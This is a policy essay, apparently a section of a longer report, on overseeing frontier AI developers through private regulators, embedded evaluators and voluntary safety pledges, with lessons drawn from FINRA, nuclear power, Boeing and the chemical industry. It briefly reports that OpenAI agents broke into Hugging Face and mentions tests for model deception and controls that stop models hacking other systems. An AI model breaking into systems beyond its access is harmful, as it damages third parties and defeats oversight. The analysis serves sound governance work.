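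Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, as bond issuers did with credit-rating agencies, so the system depends on the government noticing leniency. The government could often do this for ordinary harms by counting complaints or errors, but catastrophes are too rare for that to work. Suppose one regulator's methods leave a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a lax competitor's leave 5%. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is 95% under the careful regulator and 77% under the lax one. The government would most likely see two clean records and learn almost nothing about which regulator was lax.

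Officials could measure something that happens more often, such as testers getting dangerous instructions out of a model. Thomas objects that the government would then have to develop and run its own tests to check the regulators' work, so two sets of experts would do the same job. He would have the government or its official body require particular procedures, which are easier to verify. But a developer can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

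Other versions would make private regulation optional and reward companies that join. Under California's S.B. 813, still pending when Thomas wrote, a state commission would license private verifiers, and a developer that passed their checks would receive some protection from lawsuits. The reward might attract developers that were already careful, but a developer that expected to fail could stay out, which is why Thomas thinks a voluntary scheme can't stop a race.

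### What makes an auditor independent

All these schemes need people to examine the models, and developers currently choose those people. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI rest either on the company's own tests or on tests by outsiders the company selected. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes third-party assessment as a complement to internal safety work, and says the right mix depends partly on a developer's in-house expertise. This is sensible engineering advice, but a developer that follows it decides for itself how much scrutiny it needs.

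In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies. Days later, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make such evaluations credible.

Evaluators first need access to the company, because someone who can only type questions into a finished model can't find out how the company trained it or whether staff ignored a warning. The letter's signatories want evaluators to see the same systems, data and offices as the senior employees who assess similar risks, except for customers' sensitive data, and to talk to staff one to one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access will achieve little if there are too few evaluators or the company ignores their findings. Apollo, which tests models for signs of deception,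 suggests that evaluators try to disprove a developer's specific safety claims.

The signatories ask that no developer own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its fee depend on what it finds. A developer could follow these rules and still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes that a clearinghouse accredit and fund evaluators, and Tech Policy Press has published a plan for a common fund under an independent nonprofit. The Council on Foreign Relations article on an AI regulator would let developers pay for shared testing equipment but bar industry money from reaching the people who define "safe". It would also tie multi-year funding to multi-year access so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

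The signatories want evaluators to publish their methods, their findings, the terms of their access, and any disagreements among themselves or with the company's staff, so that everyone else can judge the work. A developer could temporarily remove material to protect trade secrets, privacy or security. This exception could be large, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack might itself be dangerous. The Council proposes deciding before testing starts what to make public, what to show only to the developer, and what the government should classify.

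In the letter, protection from retaliation means protection from vindictive lawsuits and from losing funding after an unflattering report. A developer can retaliate more easily by not inviting the evaluator back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's detailed standard, AEF-1 (dated to December 2025 by Transluce's *Governance* page), can't deal with this threat. Bak-Coleman also finds that the standard doesn't cover recent employment at a developer or pending job offers, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

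Bak-Coleman had already questioned the Forum's membership in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He traces the funding of many of its twelve organisations to the same philanthropic network, and notes that the head of one of them used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. This does not prove that any evaluation was biased, and few people who could do this work have never worked for a developer or taken money from the field's main donors. The letter also attracted people from outside that circle, such as Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI. But the gaps he describes in the standard are real, and requiring evaluators to wait before taking a job with a company they had examined would close one of them.

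The AI Evaluator Forum acknowledges that its conditions need codifying and enforcing. *Trust Needs Evidence*, a statement of principles that researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations published in October 2026, calls for shared standards so that people can compare results between countries. Without such standards, two auditors can both call a model safe and mean different things. The statement's 141 signatories include company staff, government representatives, academics and civil-society leaders, according to Pielemeier.

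Even a fully independent auditor may examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. For instance, a certificate covering biological weapons risks might reassure a hospital that is buying the model for a very different purpose.

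### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt by a technology company to submit to outside judgement without being legally required to. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the board's members, recommends that AI developers set up bodies with funding the company can't take back, fixed terms for members, and published decisions that the company must answer in public. It contrasts such bodies with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has appointed a majority of the company's directors, but its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve for only a year, and shareholders have poorly understood powers to overrule it.

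In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026), a third member of the Oversight Board, also draws on the Board's experience to assess what AI oversight would require. Yoshino and Lemos credit Nossel with the criticism that the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism and recognises no rights for users. An outside body needs a standard that the company can't rewrite when it becomes inconvenient, such as international human rights law, which the Oversight Board uses.

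The Board has made more than 200 binding decisions about whether particular posts should stay up, and more than 300 non-binding policy recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Meta had responded to 326 of them by December 2025, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. These figures show that Meta takes part, but a small clarification counts the same as a major reform. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* criticises the Board for offering no meaningful measure of its impact and for avoiding the hardest questions.

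The Board's funding is another weakness, because Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that pays for it, although Just Security finds that this has not compromised the Board's independence. The limits on the Board's power were clearer in January 2025, when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board could criticise how Meta had made the changes, but it could not stop them. A similar body at an AI developer might rule fairly on a chatbot's individual refusals while the company decided alone whether to train a much more powerful model.

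### FINRA's record

FINRA took its present form in 2007, but its main predecessor, which also ran the Nasdaq stock market, dates from 1939. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq's dealers hardly ever quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept a gap of at least 25 cents between the prices at which the dealers bought and sold, and investors paid the difference. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the self-regulator had failed to police its members, and made it give the public more seats on its board.

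Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in December 2008, was a worse failure. Madoff had chaired Nasdaq and served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. FINRA's examiners visited his brokerage regularly without uncovering the scheme, and FINRA later set up an office for whistleblowers. The SEC also missed the fraud despite repeated tips, so public supervision did not make up for the private body's failure.

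More ordinary misconduct is also common. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used FINRA's public records and found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, and 44% of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year. The public records are an achievement of the system, because investors can look up an adviser before handing over money. But the system tolerates many repeat offenders, and society can withstand the harm from bad financial advice in a way that it could not withstand the harm from a model that helps people make pathogens.

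Thomas reports that the SEC has compared self-regulation with the alternatives several times and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has a stake in that conclusion, because it would have to do much of FINRA's work if FINRA closed. In an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) argues that the history of financial regulation supports only a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, alongside public oversight.

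### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power offers the most encouraging precedent. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission blamed poor training and management as well as faulty equipment, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By December the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

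INPO sends teams to each plant roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other companies, who watch operators at work and compare them with the best in the industry. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also charges more for plants with poor grades.

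American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and no American power reactor has melted down since the accident. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules afterward and companies gained experience. INPO and the NRC also both missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid.

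The sociologist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had influence because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, which gave each company a strong interest in how the others behaved. But he also described a case in which peer pressure failed until the government regulator closed a plant. INPO had complained for years about the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives left the following year.

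INPO keeps its plant reports secret so that staff will speak frankly, which is the opposite of what the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. Secrecy is easier to accept in nuclear power because the NRC has its own inspectors at every plant and publishes their reports. Frontier AI has no comparable public inspectors, so people outside the companies would learn about a danger only from private auditors.

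### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on private engineers to certify parts of aircraft for decades because it can't employ enough specialists to check everything. For much of that time, it appointed these engineers and dealt with them directly. A 2005 rule let manufacturers choose and manage them instead. When the FAA proposed the change, its inspectors' union objected that it was outsourcing government work.

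Boeing was operating under these rules when it developed the 737 MAX. The FAA handed over more of the work as the project went on, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

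Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A congressional investigation had also uncovered an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among respondents who did certification work for the FAA, 39% reported potential undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve employees who do this work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

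### Why private checks succeed or fail

The careers of Boeing's checkers depended on a company that would lose money if they found a problem. INPO's reviewers mostly judge plants owned by other companies, and FINRA's examiners don't work for the brokers they visit. Embedded AI evaluators would have an outside employer, which is a clear improvement on Boeing's arrangement, but they would spend their days among the developer's staff and might hope to join them. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but it would sacrifice some of the knowledge that makes embedding them worthwhile.

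Companies also police each other more seriously when one company's failure hurts them all. The nuclear operators were in that position, but brokers mostly are not, because a fraud at one firm rarely closes the others. AI developers are in the nuclear operators' position when the risk is a catastrophe, but they are closer to the brokers for harms such as discriminatory hiring software.

Nuclear operators also had less to lose than AI developers do by sharing their methods. In INPO's early years, most of them were regional monopolies, so a company could share its best methods with another without losing customers to it. AI developers compete for the same customers and investors, and their methods for making a model safer may reveal how to make it more capable. A supervised body could protect those secrets, but its members would still have a motive to tell it as little as possible.

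In all three industries a public agency was supposed to be able to overrule the private checkers, and the results depended on whether it knew when to step in. The NRC had its own staff at Peach Bottom, while the FAA had delegated so much that it did not understand the software it was approving. An agency supervising frontier AI would therefore need enough engineers to repeat some of the tests itself, which would reduce the savings that make delegation attractive.

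Nuclear inspectors and aircraft engineers could also rely on long-established sciences, but the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that nobody has a settled method for assessing frontier models, and that a model's certificate soon goes out of date because developers keep changing the model. It recommends certifying a developer's procedures and monitoring them continuously, but admits that early findings deserve only provisional confidence. A private body could therefore meet every condition for independence and still be wrong about whether a model was safe.

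### Votes for workers and the public

The precedents give the public very little direct power. FINRA's member firms elect some of the industry representatives on its board, but investors don't elect the public representatives. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from the public's priorities. INPO answers to the companies that run nuclear plants. Thomas would let anyone comment on proposed rules and let the agency reject them, but the only board seats he assigns to particular organisations go to developers.

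The Council's article proposes reserved seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments, with protected funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. This would give some outsiders a vote, though Congress would have to choose the organisations. Unions have a good claim to a seat, because the FAA inspectors' union saw the danger of delegation long before the crashes. But Thomas's body would cover only catastrophic risks and explicitly exclude job losses. Unless Congress widened its purpose, a union representative on its board could vote on tests for biological weapons but not on how employers used AI in hospitals or offices.

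## Whether companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Congress has not yet created a supervised body for frontier AI, so beyond ordinary law and a few state statutes, developers' obligations to the American public are mostly their own promises. Developers made joint pledges in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and several wrote their own policies, so there are now three years of evidence on how well they keep such promises.

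A company that keeps a commitment might have done the same thing without it. Most of the evidence on AI shows only whether companies kept their commitments. The best evidence on whether commitments change behaviour comes from the chemical industry.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Nobody cancelled the commitments when President Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI.

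Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and each had to supply a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

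A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely across commitments.

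| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% | Fourteen companies got full marks |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety | 64% | Only Anthropic got full marks |
| Research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% | Only Google got full marks |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with government |
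| Attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Apply AI to problems such as climate change, and educate workers and the public | 35% | No company scored for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored nothing |
| Protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored nothing |

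The 92% average for marking AI-generated content overstates compliance, because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%, which was still the best result. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of a coalition that had already developed a shared technical standard for marking content, so they had an existing way to comply.

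The paper gives Palantir 0% on the commitment to protect model weights in one place and 100% in another, so that commitment has two possible averages. Either one is the lowest of any commitment. The average is low partly because the White House gave every company the same list, including some that hardly developed models. Companies also have a good reason not to publish how they guard their weights. Even so, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented two of the three precautions, and the researchers think other companies could disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

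A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so companies may have done considerably more than their scores reflect. Their replies to MIT Technology Review in 2024 are some evidence that they haven't. The magazine asked the first seven signatories how they had met their commitments, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the answers contained less evidence of progress on sharing information and on outside reporting of flaws than on red-teaming and watermarking, and companies that had done much more than was publicly known would presumably have mentioned it.

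The researchers also scored leniently where the wording was vague, giving credit for any constructive step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Some companies rated themselves even more generously. Meta claimed that publishing documents about its models met the commitment to share information, but the researchers had already counted those documents under public reporting. Salesforce cited a scheme that pays people for finding security flaws, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI.

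These scores don't show how much the pledge changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, although both groups had more than 15 months to comply. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of the 53% average reflects what companies would have done without the pledge.

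Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report after six months, stating what they did and which of those actions they would not have taken without the commitments. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. The page makes it easier to check whether Anthropic has kept its commitments, though Anthropic decides what counts as compliance.

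### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

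| Published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024) |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Around the Paris summit, early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
| Not on METR's 2025 list | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The deadline seems to have mattered. Three companies had frameworks before they signed anything, but seven of the other nine published theirs around the time of the Paris summit. This is better evidence that a pledge changed behaviour than anything in the White House scores, because it is hard to see why else so many companies would have finished the same kind of document within a few weeks.

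The eight missing companies faced no penalty because the pledge contained none. Several of them were not competing at the frontier, so counting all eight overstates what the public lost from their silence. xAI, which was competing at the frontier, published a draft and promised to replace it with a final version within three months, but took about six.

The frameworks that companies did publish were often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that followed the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The paper also found that companies hedged their plans to pause development.

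Publishing a framework was also the easiest part of the pledge. Signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but they cannot check whether it keeps its promise to stop until it reaches a threshold and discloses that it has.

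Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept even simpler commitments. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and it published a short safety document for the model some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and it had labelled the first version experimental. The Seoul text doesn't specify whether experimental releases are covered or who should decide.

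### Anthropic rewrites its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each. Its central promise was that if a model's abilities reached a level for which Anthropic had not finished the safeguards, the company would pause training or hold the model back until it had.

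The policy did affect what Anthropic released. In May 2025 the company applied its third-level protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic could keep its commitment without delaying the release.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the central promise of its safety policy. According to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Perrigo, 2026), the third version committed the company to delaying development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, Anthropic promised to be more open by publishing a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It also promised to try to match or exceed its competitors' safety work. The new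 version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests for dangerous abilities had given ambiguous results, so the company often couldn't tell whether a model had reached a danger threshold. The strictest safeguards, such as security against a determined foreign government, might be beyond any single company. Anthropic had also hoped that policies like its own would lead to regulation, but the federal government had moved away from regulating. If a careful developer stopped alone, the company argued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead.

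Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without the fixed thresholds that trigger a halt, danger could grow a little with each model and never set off an alarm.

A more basic objection is that it was predictable in 2023 that competitors would not wait. A promise to pause is valuable because it applies when pausing would hurt the company's business. If a company withdraws the promise as that point approaches, outsiders have reason to trust its next one less. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a company whose rivals are moving fast.

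Kaplan's reasoning is still hard to dismiss, since it describes the two-company race game from the position of one of the players. But if he is right, that is a reason not to rely on individual companies' promises at all. OpenAI had written a similar escape clause into its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

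Anthropic describes the policy as a "voluntary framework". By July 2026 it had issued four further versions, three of them between 29 April and 8 July. It publishes a marked-up comparison showing the changes in each new version, but readers learn about them after the company has decided. A regulator would normally have to propose such changes and invite comment first.

### The training delay of November 2026

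Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic put off its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive part of building it, by at least six weeks. It also suspended the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

By then, Karpf and others had judged that Anthropic was leading the race, so the delay was roughly what one would expect from the weaker promise made in February. Amodei instead presented the delay as a voluntary first step towards the law he was proposing. He still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable.

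Outside forecasters think the delay will achieve very little directly. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This is probably partly because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime. Lifland welcomed the essay but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

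Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model can help to build its successor may have a larger effect, because it applies to every model that advances the frontier. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate its own development to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei suggested for a law, would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

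Häggström (2026) was blunter in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading Amodei's second essay, he revised the reduced speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

These estimates depend on uncertain models of how fast AI can improve itself, and they leave out any effect on other companies. Amodei's defence of voluntary action relies on that effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice led them to choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

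The early history of safety frameworks gives this some support. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic did, and Google followed five months later. But companies can also copy weaker safeguards, as OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals shows. In early December, it was still too soon to know whether competitors would copy the November measures.

It is also unclear how much the measures cost Anthropic. A company that holds back new models gives up some sales. But Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their offering price the week before, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh, so investors evidently didn't think the news was very bad for the company.

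### The White House accord of September 2026

The most recent joint pledge is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it on 29 September as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier pledges, are not among the signatories. Each company promised to take four steps:

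1. Adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the authority to monitor the models and the controls.
3. Engage an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. Set up an independent committee of its board of directors to review the reports of the internal team and the auditor.

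The second step addresses a real weakness, since concerned employees can do little to protect the public if managers can overrule them to meet a deadline. Duball writes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing.

The accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism. According to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Unlike a constitution, it gives nobody the power to overrule a signatory. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had already promised to.

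The text also contained no dates. Over the next two months the administration supplied an overseer and some deadlines.

| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone to oversee the accord | Trump named four officials in October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence |
| Internal controls | Companies to announce a plan and timetable by 31 December, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
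| Internal team | Companies to form it by 31 December |
| External auditor | Companies to hire one by 31 December |
| Board committee | Companies to "aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Trump said Clayton's group, the Super Intelligence Force, would consult consumers, religious organisations and public-interest groups as well as AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so its members can ask a company for something and publicise a refusal, but they can't use the accord to force it to comply.

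The group met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the deadlines. More than nine weeks had passed since the signing and most of the agreed steps were still to come, but nothing was due yet, so no company was in breach. The deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments because by February anyone will be able to ask each company whether it has an auditor and whether its board committee has met.

The content of the steps will be harder to judge. The companies agreed to put in place "minimum internal standards", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If each company writes its own standards, an auditor can truthfully report that the company meets them even if they are weak. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an auditing firm calls the arrangement's treatment of auditors a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors.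 Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does let the companies choose their auditors, without the safeguards that make an auditor independent.

Amodei has said that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's current work with embedded evaluators. But an auditor who visits occasionally to check paperwork would also satisfy the accord's third step, so in practice that step could be very different from embedded evaluation.

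### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry faced public anger and the prospect of strict new laws, and responded with a programme called Responsible Care. From 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to follow codes on pollution prevention, plant safety, transport, emergency planning and other subjects. Members assessed their own progress without outside inspectors in those years, and the association had no record of expelling companies that fell short.

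Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law already required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register. They used these reports for more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. They estimated the pollution expected from a plant of a given size and line of business, compared each plant's actual pollution with that estimate, and then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

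Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than other chemical companies, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies with poor records had also been more likely to join.

King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. Membership made a company look responsible to the public, whatever it did, so a heavy polluter could benefit from a reputation that other members had paid to improve. Supporters of industry programmes expect shared values, technical advice and peer pressure to prevent this. Responsible Care had all three, but they were too weak without a credible threat of punishment.

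Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. In a companion study, however, they found that members' plants released more toxic pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. The reason may be that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on people downwind.

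AI developers' incentives differ in the same way between catastrophes and everyday harms. The comparison is imperfect because six companies can watch one another more easily than hundreds can, and because AI developers that sign pledges tend to have better safety records than those that don't.

Without a statute requiring every plant, member or not, to report its pollution in comparable figures, researchers could not have discovered that Responsible Care was failing. AI has no such register. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish about themselves, so a programme that merely produced good documents could have scored as well as one that worked.

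### Promises that last and promises that lapse

Companies most reliably keep promises that also help their business. All sixteen companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which serves as advertising. Under the same commitment, they promised to publish the results of safety evaluations, but only five did. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given trust and safety teams real resources or authority, an internal change that customers do not see.

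It also helps if outsiders can easily tell whether a company has kept its word. Seven companies produced frameworks around the Paris deadline, when journalists and campaigners were counting how many had done so. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. This promise was as precise as any in the field, but that did not help because nobody outside the company could see where its computing power went. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team doing the research never received anything close to that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

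Anthropic says it kept a precise promise from its new roadmap. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met this goal in October, almost three months early. The target wasn't trivial, since the company had said beforehand that it was only moderately confident of succeeding. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Success also made its products safer to sell and didn't require it to give anything up.

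Companies are least likely to keep promises that would later require them to give up something valuable to a competitor. Google abandoned its pledge not to build AI for weapons once it had rivals for the work, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it ever had to keep it. Both companies may have meant what they said, but they made their promises when keeping them required little sacrifice, and they retained the power to change them if that sacrifice grew.

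Companies sometimes make sacrifices voluntarily, as Anthropic did in November. The public can't count on them, because the company decides whether to wait six weeks or two.

Judging by this record, the six signatories of the White House accord will probably all have auditors by early 2027, because appointing an auditor is easy and visible and has a deadline. The accord will be harder to keep when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that a company is about to release and a competitor has just released a better one.

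## Whether company influence bends the rules

Companies can also change what they have to do by influencing a rule before it takes effect. This is legal, and officials often need to hear from the people who build AI. Critics often call this influence regulatory capture.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, make that charge testable by requiring both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. A bad law that companies had nothing to do with isn't capture, and neither is a good law that they lobbied for. Anyone who alleges capture in a particular case therefore has to answer three questions:

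1. Did the text move towards what companies asked for?
2. Would it have moved that way without them?
3. Is the public worse off as a result?

Letters and successive drafts usually show whether a text changed. It is much harder to tell whether it would have changed without the companies, because they are rarely the only ones asking for a change. Whether the public is worse off depends on what one wants the law to achieve. The experts in the study named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation, competitiveness and preventing harm, so two people could agree about everything a company did and still disagree about whether it amounted to regulatory capture.

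### How companies reach policymakers

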